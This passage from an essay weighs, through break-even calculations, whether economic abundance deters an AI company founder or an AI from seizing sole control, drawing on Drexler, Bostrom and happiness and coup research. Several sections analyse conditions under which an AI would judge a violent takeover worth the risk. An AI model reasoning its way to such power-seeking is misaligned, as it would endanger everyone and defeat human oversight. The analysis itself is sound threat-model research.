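Suppose it refers to the fraction of the economy devoted to the cause. Personal wants, which the share fully satisfies, are worth 0.99. Devoting the whole economy to the cause is worth 0.01, half of it is worth 0.005, and so on. The share then gives 0.99 + 0.00001, and sole control gives 1. (This ignores personal spending, which would reduce the share too little to notice.) If failure is worth nothing, the break-even chance of gaining sole control is 99 percent.

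Now suppose the founder values the cause in proportion to the absolute amount it receives. Personal wants are worth 1 when satisfied, and every $1,000 trillion a year for the cause is worth another 1. The cause adds 0.1 to the founder's utility under the guaranteed share and 100 under sole control. The break-even chance is 1.1/101, or about 1 percent.

Both founders have a satiable part that the share satisfies and a linear part that looks small from their current position. The difference comes from how much the whole economy is worth to each of them, which is fixed at 0.01 by definition on the fractional scale, regardless of the economy's size, but grows with the economy on the absolute scale.

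The second case gives a different result in today's economy of $100 trillion a year. A founder with 0.1 percent of it has $100 billion, still more than enough for their personal wants. Using the entire world economy for the cause would add only 0.1, so the break-even chance is 91 percent. After 1,000-fold growth, the same founder, with unchanged values, needs only a 1 percent chance. For the founder who counts fractions, the break-even chance is 99 percent both before and after the growth.

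One could find out which scale a founder uses by asking whether controlling an economy twice as large would be twice as good for their cause. Someone who wants every country to adopt a particular constitution may say no, since there is only one world to persuade, while someone who wants to pay for as many happy lives as possible would say yes. Either founder could accurately say something like "I'm mostly selfish", so such a statement gives little reassurance by itself.

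### Scruples, damage and near-certain success

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes much the same choice for an AI that might try to take over the world. It lists five factors: how satisfied the AI would be with its best peaceful option, how much it would value having taken over, how likely it is to succeed, how much it would dislike failing, and how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way. The first four match terms in the calculation above. The fifth, which the essay calls inhibition, would be useful to add to the calculation for people too.

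Suppose a founder would dislike lying, breaking the law or killing people to gain sole control, even if the attempt succeeded. We can subtract this dislike from the utility of sole control. If the cause counts by fraction, sole control adds just under 0.01, so a dislike worth 0.01 cancels the gain and the founder should refuse even if success is certain. The linear founder's dislike would have to outweigh the value of 99.9 percent of the economy. Ordinary decency can therefore be enough to stop someone whose wants are nearly satisfied by the guaranteed share, but it might do little to stop someone with a vast use for resources.

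The essay also notes that the world available after a takeover may be worse than the one the AI wanted. For example, an AI might want to rule a peaceful kingdom but be able to take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. The logarithmic founder's break-even chance would rise from 77 to 83 percent if fighting destroyed nine-tenths of the economy, or if the founder had to split the resources equally with nine allies.

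These considerations matter less as success becomes more certain. The essay uses an example from Nick Bostrom, in which an AI that wants to make a single paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. This makes sense for the AI only if the takeover has almost no downside. Even a 1 percent chance that people would shut it down and destroy the paperclip makes the plan much less appealing. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses decision theory to reach a related conclusion, that the tendency to seek power is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In other cases, it may be impossible even to rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing its goals.

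A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that even an AI that doesn't share human values could do better through peaceful trade than through a violent takeover, and that a takeover can be easy and still not be worth it. War is wasteful and others will fight back, whereas the AI could sell its labour and buy huge numbers of paperclips. The commenter is right if trade would give the AI nearly as much as conquest. But an AI that values paperclips linearly and can expect only 0.1 percent of all resources from trade is in the same position as the linear founder. Even if war destroyed nine-tenths of the economy and failed 99 times out of 100, the AI could expect as much from war as from trade.

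### Drexler's "Paretotopian" argument

The engineer Eric Drexler has a more optimistic account of how growth changes the incentive to grab resources. He presented it in a 2018 talk and developed it in an article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Drexler uses "Paretotopian" to describe futures that a wide range of people today would strongly prefer, in which almost everyone is better off.

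He starts with two parties who each hold half of a fixed quantity of resources, so one can gain only what the other loses. If the total grows by 50 percent, both can gain, but a party that takes 90 percent of the new total leaves the other with 15 percent of the original total, down from 50 percent. If the total grows 1,000-fold, a party that takes 90 percent still leaves the other with 200 times what it started with.

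Drexler then assumes logarithmic utility and argues that, seen from the starting point, the difference between getting 50 and 90 percent of the enlarged total is relatively small. Trying for 90 percent invites resistance and could cause a destructive conflict. As he puts it in the talk, "greed brings risk". He concludes that the expected gain from trying to grab everything is negative once that risk is included, so each party does better to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

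The key word is "relatively". Going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies a party's resources by 1.8, which adds ln 1.8, or 0.59 units of utility, however large the total is. Growth doesn't shrink the prize for greed at all. It raises what a party gets without being greedy, and so raises what the party has to lose. If a failed grab leaves a party with only what it holds today, the break-even chance rises with growth as follows:

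| Growth of the total | Utility gained from a fair half | Extra utility from taking 90% | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 0.59 | 92% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 13.82 | 0.59 | 96% |

The figure for 1,000-fold growth is ln 1000/ln 1800. So if its assumptions hold, the argument gives both parties a strong reason for restraint. But three of those assumptions may not fit an AI company leader.

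One assumption is that the loser of a conflict gets none of the growth. If the loser instead kept 10 percent of the enlarged total, the break-even chance of winning would be ln 5/ln 9, or 73 percent, however much the economy grew. Even millionfold growth would then give no additional reason for restraint.

The result also depends on the size of the shares. A party with half of everything can at most double its resources by taking the rest, which adds 0.69 units of utility. The founder with 0.1 percent could multiply theirs by 1,000, which adds 6.9. Suppose this founder has $100 billion a year today, would have $100 trillion after 1,000-fold growth, and would fall back to $100 billion after a failed attempt to take everything. The attempt would break even at a 50 percent chance of success, compared with 92 percent for Drexler's parties. His argument is therefore much more persuasive for two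 great powers splitting the world than for one person with a thousandth of it.

The remaining assumption, which Drexler raises himself, is that people face what is in effect a single decision about a very large expansion, not a series of small ones. He imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year. In one scenario, their income either stays at $100,000 or rises to $200,000. In the other, it rises to either $100 million or $200 million. Under logarithmic utility, the difference between the two outcomes matters equally in both scenarios, but Drexler thinks most people would care far more about it in the first. He infers that how much people value a gain depends on the position from which they view it, which is why he says the single decision is important to his argument.

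The arithmetic supports his concern. Suppose a party faces the choice again each time the total doubles, and keeps its current holdings if it gambles and loses. A fair half would double its resources, while 90 percent would multiply them by 3.6. The gamble then breaks even if the chance of winning is ln 2/ln 3.6, or 54 percent, at every step. A party that would never risk a 1,000-fold gain for a little more might well risk a single doubling.

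A simpler explanation for Drexler's two scenarios may also be that utility flattens out faster than a logarithm. If utility is *−1/c*, the gap between $100,000 and $200,000 is worth 1,000 times as much as the gap between $100 million and $200 million, however much the person already has. In that case, founders will lose interest in more resources as they grow richer. But if the difference is a matter of viewpoint, a founder who has become used to $100 million may want the next doubling as badly as they once wanted $200,000, and agreements to share the gains would have to be made before the gains arrive.

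They would also have to come from people who believe in the gains. In the talk, Drexler complained that serious policy discussion didn't take such expansion into account. A founder who expects the economy to grow by half has only the 41 percent in the table to restrain them, even if the economy is actually about to grow 1,000-fold.

Drexler lists some influences outside the calculation. Conflict should be reduced because some wants are satiable and because one person's use of information doesn't prevent another's. He thinks abundance only partly helps with the desire for status, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem. *Considerations for growing the pie* offers a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on diminishing returns. People with different values can each spend their resources on enlarging the total or on enlarging their own part, and all of them would significantly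 prefer that everyone enlarge the total. That gives them a good reason to agree to do so, though someone who can break the agreement and win may still be tempted.

### Allocation when resources are abundant

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask how abundance should change the way society divides its resources. They use the same contrast between values that a small part of the economy could satisfy and values that always compete for more resources. Their conclusions are about which policies would be desirable, not about what a founder will do.

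In one example, 5 percent of world output pays for an income of $40,000 a year for everyone, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. By one calculation, this would require an economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017. In an economy 1,000 times the present size, the income alone would take about a third of 1 percent of output.

When a state is rich enough to give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1 percent of its output, whether the people in control are generous at all matters much more than whether they are very generous. The difference between giving 0.1 percent and nothing is crucial, while the difference between 1 and 10 percent may hardly matter. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They apply it to any value that needs few resources and that nobody directly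 opposes. For instance, a planner who cares only slightly about animals might allow factory farming in a poor society but would restrict it in a sufficiently rich one.

They mention two ways to secure such a future. Many people with different values could each keep some influence, or one extremely powerful person could happen to be slightly generous. Relying on the second is much riskier. If there is a 20 percent chance that any given ruler cares nothing for others, sole control carries a 20 percent risk that everyone else gets nothing. If ten such people each held a tenth of the economy and their attitudes were independent, the chance that all ten cared nothing for others would be about one in ten million. Any one of them who did care could pay for everybody's basic income.

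Founders might favour dividing resources for selfish reasons too. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody knows who will create advanced AI, and that most people's marginal utility from wealth falls fairly fast, so some form of insurance that redistributes the gains would benefit most of them. Suppose ten founders each have a 10 percent chance of ending up with the whole $100,000 trillion a year, and the losers get $10,000. To a founder with logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth about $200,000 a year for certain. An agreement to divide everything equally would guarantee each of them $10,000 trillion. (A linear founder would be indifferent, since the average is the same.)

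They suggest that the marginal utility of power also falls quickly for most people, who would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power over none. This seems plausible, but it may mainly show that people put a special value on running their own lives. We can't infer from it how much someone who already has that control would give up for power over a million others.

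Universal abundance also poses a problem for the argument about founders, because it makes failure less bad. If even a defeated founder kept a guaranteed income and all those goods, and their personal wants went no further, they would have only the cause to lose, like a founder who had hidden money from the courts. In the case where personal wants are worth 0.99 and the cause 0.01, failure would then be worth 0.99 instead of nothing, and the break-even chance would fall from 99 percent to 0.1 percent.

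## Do personal wants run out as wealth grows?

A founder gains little from sole control if the guaranteed share already meets almost all of their wants. Researchers can test part of this premise for personal wants. They have measured how happy people are at different incomes and asked how much money people would want in an ideal life. How billionaires use their money is weaker evidence. Nobody has ever had an income like the founder's $100 trillion a year, so all of these findings must be extrapolated far beyond the incomes observed.

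### Happiness at different incomes

The best-known evidence that wants run out is *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010), which analysed more than 450,000 responses that the polling company Gallup collected from US residents in 2008 and 2009. Gallup asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt happy, sad or stressed for much of it. People also rated their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Daily feelings improved with household income up to about $75,000 a year but not beyond that, while life ratings kept rising. People with more than $120,000 rated their lives 0.23 points higher than people with $90,000 to $120,000, who rated theirs 0.23 points higher than the next group down.

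Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed US adults at random moments how they felt right then, and they gave 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with nearly the same slope above $80,000 (0.110) as below it (0.109). Killingsworth suspected that Gallup's questions had hidden the rise, because well over 80 percent of high earners' answers about positive feelings were already the best possible, which left happier people no way to give a better one.

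The two sides then reanalysed the app data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found the plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people, whose happiness stopped rising at about $100,000. They suggest that money does little for the miseries that remain at that income, such as bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30 percent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. But median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000, and in the Gallup data a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache.

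Other researchers have found less of a rise, or none. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites work on US and German surveys that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. A 2018 worldwide study by Jebb and colleagues found satiation at $95,000 for life ratings and $60,000 to $70,000 for daily feelings, according to *Behavioral economics*, a paper on the happiness of investors. In some regions, life ratings even fell at higher incomes. Ray writes for Gallup that the researchers thought longer hours and heavier responsibilities might be the cause. Those wouldn't affect someone living on a guaranteed share. Killingsworth points out that Jebb's team also measured feelings with yes-or-no answers, but that doesn't explain the plateau in life ratings.

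### Diminishing returns without a plateau

If happiness rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, it has diminishing returns but no ceiling, like the logarithmic founder's utility. On Killingsworth's line, the difference in happiness between households on $20,000 and $60,000 is the same as between households on $60,000 and $180,000, although the second income gap is three times as large.

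If we plot income in ordinary dollars, the same line becomes a curve that looks almost flat at high incomes. Kahneman and Deaton warned that people had often mistaken this flattening for satiation.

The founder's position looks different on the two graphs. Happiness rises five points between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or about four points for every tenfold rise in income. Sole control pays 1,000 times as much as the share, so if the line continued, it would make the founder about 12 points happier. That is more than twice the measured difference between a poor household and a rich one.

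But the line can't continue indefinitely on a scale that ends at 100. Going from $250,000 to the founder's share would add about 35 points, so someone who scored 65 at $250,000 would reach 100 before gaining sole control. Either happiness levels off at some income far above those Killingsworth measured, or people at 100 can still become happier in ways the scale doesn't record.

### Millionaires and the very rich

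Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, examined whether life satisfaction levels off at much greater wealth. He compared 33,269 people in the US with two wealthy groups from earlier studies, of 2,129 and 49 people. Life satisfaction on a 7-point scale ranged from just above 4 for people with low incomes to nearly 6 for the wealthiest, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports. The gap between middle-income and wealthy people was nearly three times as large as the gap between low- and middle-income people. Killingsworth concluded that life satisfaction is far from its peak at middle incomes.

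However, the wealthy groups differ from the others in more than money. The larger group appears to be the first sample in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), which matches it in size and description. Those millionaires lived in 17 countries, and only 24 percent were in the US. About 70 percent were men, and most were middle-aged or older, whereas the median age in Killingsworth's 2021 sample was 33. The other 49 wealthy people came from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans. Some of the jump in satisfaction could therefore come from age, nationality or the date of the survey.

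We can test whether wealth caused the jump by comparing the millionaires with each other. If it did, those with over $15 million should be clearly more satisfied than those with $1.5 to $2.9 million. Extending the line from low to middle incomes would predict a difference of around 0.7 points, if we take $20,000 as a low income and assume that income rises in proportion to wealth. The averages for all the wealth bands fell between 5.79 and 5.97, a difference of less than 0.2 points. That looks much more like satiation than the comparison between groups does, although it isn't quite a plateau.

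Donnelly and colleagues also studied a second sample of 2,026 millionaires, who rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Only those with more than $10 million were happier than those with $1 to $1.9 million, and average ratings across the wealth bands ranged from 7.72 to 8.03. About 37 percent said that no increase in wealth would raise their happiness by even one point, which could mean either that they had enough or that money had nothing to do with what they lacked. The researchers then asked those who named an amount and had rated their happiness below 9 how much wealth they would need to reach 10. The most common answer was ten times their current wealth, followed by five times and double.

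These answers were similar at every level of wealth. People with $10 million wanted to multiply their wealth by about as much as people with $1 million did, although the survey suggests that being ten times richer would have made little difference to their happiness. People's mistaken expectations of more wealth matter more for predicting a power grab than the disappointment that would follow. A founder who believes that the next tenfold increase will make them happy has a reason to seek it, even if the last one didn't.

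All of these comparisons are between different people, so they don't prove that money causes happiness. Happier people may get promoted more often and earn more. Studies of lottery winners avoid part of this problem, because luck decides who gets the money. Donnelly and colleagues describe one in which 137 people who had won an average of about $200,000 showed a small improvement in psychological wellbeing after two years. These sums are far too small for us to learn much about a founder from them.

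### How steeply marginal utility falls

Relative risk aversion measures how fast marginal utility falls. When it is near 1, the founder's break-even chance depends heavily on its exact value. Killingsworth's slopes give a rough estimate of it if we treat a happiness score as a measure of utility.

When relative risk aversion is exactly 1, a graph of utility against the logarithm of income has the same slope everywhere. Below 1 the slope gets steeper as income rises, and above 1 it gets shallower. If typical incomes in the upper group are *R* times those in the lower group, the estimate is:

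relative risk aversion = 1 − ln(upper slope / lower slope) / ln(*R*)

A quarter of Killingsworth's main sample had household incomes below $45,000 and a quarter had incomes above $137,500, so *R* is about 3. The table applies this value of *R* to slopes from his 2021 paper and from the joint reanalysis. The reanalysis used a different happiness scale and split incomes at $100,000 instead of $80,000. The last column uses the same three payoffs as before, with $10,000 a year after a failed attempt.

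| Group | Slope at lower incomes | Slope at higher incomes | Relative risk aversion | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed adults (Killingsworth) | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.99 | 74% |
| All US participants, including those without jobs (Killingsworth) | 0.076 | 0.101 | 0.75 | 18% |
| 30th percentile of happiness (Killingsworth and colleagues) | 1.33 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 93% |
| 15th percentile of happiness (Killingsworth and colleagues) | 1.90 | 0.34 | 2.5 | almost 100% |

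The estimate for employed adults is very close to that of the logarithmic founder, whose break-even chance was 77 percent. Including people without jobs moves the estimate a good part of the way towards the square-root founder, who would gamble at a 3.2 percent chance of winning. At the 15th percentile, returns diminish even faster than for the founder with reciprocal utility, and people there might have reached satiation, since the upper slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

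*Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* also points to a number above 1 at most incomes. In that analysis, a given percentage rise in income improves life ratings most at about $665 a year. Above that income, the improvement shrinks but never disappears.

The estimates cluster around 1, where small errors change the break-even chance most. Two samples from one survey, which differ mainly in whether they include people without jobs, give break-even chances of 18 and 74 percent. The calculation also assumes that going from 60 to 65 on a happiness scale is worth as much as going from 90 to 95. If people save the last few points for very large improvements, their utility flattens less than their scores do, and the true break-even chance is lower.

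Founders may care about money more than most people do, but this matters less than one might expect. Killingsworth found that happiness rose over four times as steeply with income among people who said money was important to them as among people who said it wasn't. But multiplying all of a person's utilities by four changes none of their choices. Those choices depend on how the utility curve bends, and a difference in average steepness doesn't show whether it bends differently for people who care a lot about money.

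### How much money people say they want

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they would want in it. Participants chose one of eight imaginary lotteries, with prizes rising in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion. The largest prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. In *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, Bain (2022) explains that every lottery had the same odds so that people wouldn't choose a smaller prize because it seemed easier to win or required less work.

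In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Under a quarter of all participants chose $100 billion, according to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, but the proportion ranged from 8 percent in China to 39 percent in Indonesia, with the US at 32 percent. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, describes a peak between $1 million and $10 million, very few people at $1 billion, and a second large group at $100 billion.

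Most people didn't choose the largest prize, which is hard to reconcile with a logarithmic utility curve. The larger prizes cost nothing extra, so anyone who gets even slightly more utility from each doubling should choose the largest. People may have no use for more than $10 million, or they may think a vast fortune would bring trouble or be unfair to others. They may also have wanted to seem modest, which was easy to do because the money was imaginary.

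Choosing $100 billion doesn't prove that someone's wants are unlimited either, since a person who would be fully satisfied with $20 million loses nothing by asking for more. The founder's guaranteed share pays 1,000 times the top prize every year, so that share could satisfy anyone who chose the prize and whose wants end near $100 billion. Bain and Bongiorno offered no larger prize, so we can't tell whether those people's wants end there.

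The people who chose the top prize seem more like company founders than the others do. They tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence more. Bain found no meaningful difference by gender, education or socioeconomic status. Their large wants weren't all personal, since they were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people or address social problems, although most would still have spent it on themselves.

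### What billionaires do with their money

If personal wants run out at $10 million, billionaires should have plenty of money left over for other people. But Moorhouse and MacAskill, whose Forethought essay predicts that altruistic spending will grow as people get richer, estimate that billionaires give away only about 6 percent of their income.

This figure alone is little help in predicting what the same people would do with a share of an enormous economy. Suppose a billionaire earns $500 million a year, spends $470 million on personal wants and gives away $30 million. If their personal wants are logarithmic and they value giving linearly, their personal spending has already stopped growing. On the founder's $100 trillion a year, they would still spend $470 million on themselves and give away more than 99.999 percent. But if their utility is *0.94·ln(x) + 0.06·ln(y)*, where *x* is personal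 spending and *y* is giving, they would give away 6 percent at any income. To tell these two cases apart, we would need to know how the proportion they give changes as they get richer.

The example is also unrealistic because few billionaires spend close to 94 percent of their income on themselves. They keep much of it as shares in companies, for several possible reasons.

Someone with $10 billion may still have unmet personal wants, such as a private space programme or research into ageing, that could use up the whole fortune. For that person $10 million isn't enough, but the guaranteed share might be. Even if the founder's personal wants ran out only at $1 trillion a year, the founder would have no personal reason to seek sole control.

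A person who became rich by reinvesting everything may also carry on out of habit after they have stopped wanting anything that money can buy. Giving away billions well also takes staff and time. Habit is in one way the least reassuring explanation, because such a person won't necessarily stop when they receive a guaranteed share. But habit alone gives them no reason to risk prison or death.

Founders may also keep their shares because the shares carry votes, and selling or donating them would mean losing control of the company. Killingsworth's 2021 study suggests that control matters to ordinary people too, since people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74 percent of the association between income and happiness. A guaranteed share would give anyone plenty of control over their own life, but it might not satisfy someone who wants to keep running their company. For that person,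 an income of $100 trillion a year without any say in the company would be worth less than the calculations so far have assumed.

Comparing founders with different voting rights could separate some of these explanations. Some companies have a class of shares with extra votes, so a founder can give away most of their wealth and still control the company. If founders hold back because they fear losing control, those with such shares should give away more than other founders with similar fortunes, whereas unmet personal wants would reduce giving equally in both groups.

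### Goods that nobody can buy yet

Only 1.2 percent of the people in Killingsworth's main app sample had more than $500,000 a year, and he treated them all as having $625,000. Going from $15,000 to $625,000 takes between five and six doublings. Reaching the founder's share takes another 27, and sole control takes ten more. Even if a straight line fits the first five or six doublings, the trend might steepen or flatten long before the last.

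The people in these surveys could also buy only what existed at the time. The richest person alive in 1800 couldn't buy antibiotics or a flight to another continent, and a survey of the rich that year might have found that their wants ended at a large house with many servants. *Economic development and emotional well-being* partly addresses this problem by following 33 European countries over time, so that the goods on sale changed along with incomes. Daily feelings improved as countries grew richer, though the paper doesn't claim that growth was the cause. But this was ordinary growth over a limited period, and it didn't bring anything as radical as a much longer life or an enhanced mind.

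A much longer life might not require sole control. Medical treatments are often expensive to develop but much cheaper to supply once they exist. If it cost $10 million a year to keep one person healthy indefinitely, the founder's share could do it for 10 million people. It could also pay for a research programme as large as today's world economy. The temptation to seek sole control would be stronger for an ageing founder who expected to die before the share had grown large enough to fund the work. Like the patient who can't afford an operation, they might take a desperate gamble even though the want itself is easy to satisfy.

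A longer life also doesn't raise the break-even chance by much for a founder with logarithmic utility, even though they could then lose centuries in a failed attempt, because it makes the share and sole control more valuable in the same proportion. If failure would already take nearly everything the founder valued, losing 1,000 years instead of 40 barely changes the comparison.

Enhanced minds could use far more resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that some people will improve their biological minds, while others will upload themselves to computers and then modify themselves into many different forms. They also suggest that each person could run billions of simulations of themselves thinking for millions of years about what they value. A person might want this purely for their own benefit.

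Carl Shulman's energy figures give a sense of how much energy a personal want could take. Suppose a founder wants a billion simulated minds to reflect for a million years each. If each mind uses 20 watts at human speed, as a brain does, and proportionally more when run faster, the founder's 10¹³ watts could run them all at 500 times human speed and finish in 2,000 years. Sole control would cut that to two years. The 2,000-year wait may be acceptable to someone who expects to live for a million years, but someone who expects to live for another 50 would get the results only with sole control.

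People who can modify their own minds could also change what they want. A founder could make themselves able to enjoy a thousand times more, which would raise their satiation point as their resources grew, or they could make themselves content with what they already had. Bain thinks people's wants are already open to social influence, and points to the huge sums advertisers spend on creating new ones. Whether a founder attempts a power grab, however, depends on the curve they have when they decide, which will probably be before any of these goods are on sale. What they imagine they could do with a thousand times more may influence them as much as what they would actually enjoy.

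## Whether wealth has made seizures of power rarer

Coups and stolen elections show what people do when they have a chance to take over a country, while surveys record what they say they want. Political scientists have counted these seizures of power for decades. They have also made an older version of the argument about founders, in which democracy survives in rich countries because everyone there has too much to lose in a fight for dictatorship.

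### Why the loser of an election might accept it

Adam Przeworski (2005), a political scientist at New York University, models this argument formally in *Democracy as an equilibrium*. Political parties propose ways to redistribute income, and voters choose between them in an election. After seeing the result, each party either complies or starts a struggle for dictatorship. A party that complies gets some share of the country's income even if it lost, and it may win next time. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* describes this chance of winning later as part of what keeps democracies stable.

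The alternative is a destructive fight that gives the winner everything. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, offer two reasons why such a fight should be less tempting in a rich country. People there already consume a lot, so the extra consumption a dictator gains is worth less to them. The fight also destroys factories and equipment, and a rich economy takes longer to recover. Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, reject the second reason. They argue that a would-be dictator should care about how much there is to take, which is more in a rich country, rather than how quickly the economy recovers. They add that if marginal utility didn't fall as consumption rose, becoming a dictator would be worth much more in a rich country than in a poor one.

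The first reason depends on more assumptions than it seems to. In *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy*, Przeworski (2004) describes a simpler version in which the rich decide whether to back a military coup. Democracy taxes them to benefit everyone else, while a friendly military government would only take a cut for itself. But the military may turn against the rich, who would then have an average income and have to work for a living.

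Suppose the rich have five times the average income, *y*. After taxes they keep *3.5y* under democracy, a successful coup would give them *4.5y*, and a failed one would leave them with *y*. Assume logarithmic utility, and multiply utility after a defeat by a number *μ*, which is below 1 if former owners enjoy their income less once they have to work for it. If *q* is the chance that the coup succeeds, the rich should support it when

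q·ln(4.5y) + (1 − q)·μ·ln(y) > ln(3.5y)

The table shows how high *q* must be, with *y* measured as a multiple of average income in the poorest possible country.

| Average income | Break-even chance if defeat costs only income (μ = 1) | Break-even chance if defeat also halves utility (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 83% | 91% |
| 100 | 83% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 95% |

In the middle column, wealth makes no difference at all. A successful coup multiplies the income of the rich by 4.5/3.5 and a failed one divides it by 3.5, whether the country is Benin or Switzerland. The same thing happens with square-root and reciprocal utility. Wealth discourages the coup only if defeat brings some further loss that grows with income, which is why Przeworski warns that his assumption about defeat is "crucial". (Drexler's argument for sharing an enlarged economy had the same weak point,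 since it required the loser of a conflict to miss out on the growth.)

The result also follows from Thornley's bounded curve, under which the break-even chance rises towards 100 percent as income rises, even if defeat costs only income. So if wealth protects democracy by changing what people want, either the value of extra income must fall faster than it does under a logarithmic curve, or defeat must bring terrible non-monetary losses.

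### The record since 1950

Przeworski and Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and classified every government as a democracy or a dictatorship. They measured income per person in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Income per person | Years of democracy observed | Democracies that fell | Chance of falling in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
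| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where income was $6,055 in 1975, or very roughly $18,000 at today's prices. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level and none collapsed, although incomes were falling in 252 of those years. Of the 69 democracies in poorer countries, 39 fell.

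The exact threshold means little, because some democracy had to be the richest one to fall. It is much more impressive that democracies above the threshold had survived a combined total of about 1,000 years in 35 countries without a collapse by 1999, when Przeworski's extended data end. There would have been about 16 collapses in that time if they had fallen at the same rate as democracies with incomes between $3,001 and $6,055, which was 1.64 percent a year.

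A thousand country-years without a seizure of power can't establish that the risk is zero, though. A true rate of 0.3 percent a year would still produce such a run about one time in twenty. The years also aren't independent, since they come from the same few dozen countries in the same period of history. *Democracy, Development and the International System* argues that the effect of economic development on democracy depends on how the great powers of the time have arranged the world.

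Coups show a similar pattern. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole (1990) analysed 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that poverty made a government significantly more likely to fall to a coup. As Przeworski and Limongi summarise the results, coups were 21 times more likely in the poorest countries than in the wealthiest, and less likely when the economy was growing.

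But this may not be because officers in rich countries have what they want. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* looks only at autocracies and finds that a recession raises the probability of a coup attempt in the following year by 47 percent, while the level of income has only a weak effect. The marginal utility of wealth should fall for generals in autocracies just as it does for generals in democracies. If satisfied wants were the main reason for restraint, we would expect clearly fewer attempts in rich autocracies too.

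Wealth doesn't reliably undo a dictatorship. In Przeworski's model, the rich compare the military's cut with the taxes they would pay under democracy. Only the two percentages matter, so the rich in a wealthier country have no more reason to switch to democracy. Singapore was still a dictatorship by his definition at an income of $18,300. Boix and Stokes built their own version of the model, in which growth pushes dictators towards democracy. They also point out that in the 1950–1990 data, only 35 of the 679 yearly observations of countries with incomes above $7,000 were of dictatorships, far too few to settle the matter. Whichever model is right, we shouldn't count on the wealth of an AI economy to remove someone who had already gained sole control.

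### Did wealth do the protecting?

A country that had independent courts and secure property rights two centuries ago may have become both rich and democratic because of them. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, test for this with country fixed effects, a statistical method that removes the effect of every permanent difference between countries. They test whether a country becomes more democratic as it gets richer, rather than whether rich countries are more democratic than poor ones.

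The relationship between income and democracy disappears. Another method, which uses outside influences on income to isolate its effect, also shows no effect on democracy. The four economists trace the pattern across countries to changes over the past 500 years, during which some societies became both richer and more democratic. Their *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* extends the criticism to the claim that matters most here, that income helps established democracies survive.

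Other researchers dispute the method. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that it was bound to find no significant effect and that a small change to it reveals a strong one. Benhabib, Corvalan and Spiegel, in *Reestablishing the Income-Democracy Nexus*, used newer income data with more observations of each country and concluded that most of the evidence supports a relationship between income and democracy. Debowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Income and the eventual rise of democracy*, still call the debate unsettled, and mention China, Russia and Turkey as countries where authoritarian rule strengthened as the economy grew.

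The fixed-effects result also seems less damaging to Przeworski's theory than to the view that wealth creates democracy. If a country was a full democracy in 1950 and has tripled its income since, its democracy score hasn't risen, so a comparison with its own past treats it as evidence that income has no effect. But Przeworski's theory predicts that such a country would stay democratic as it grew richer, which is what happened.

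If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, however, old institutions prevented seizures of power in rich countries, and the wealth was a by-product. Making the economy 1,000 times larger would then give nobody, founders included, a new reason for restraint, and AI might help a small group get around those institutions.

### Rich democracies that erode

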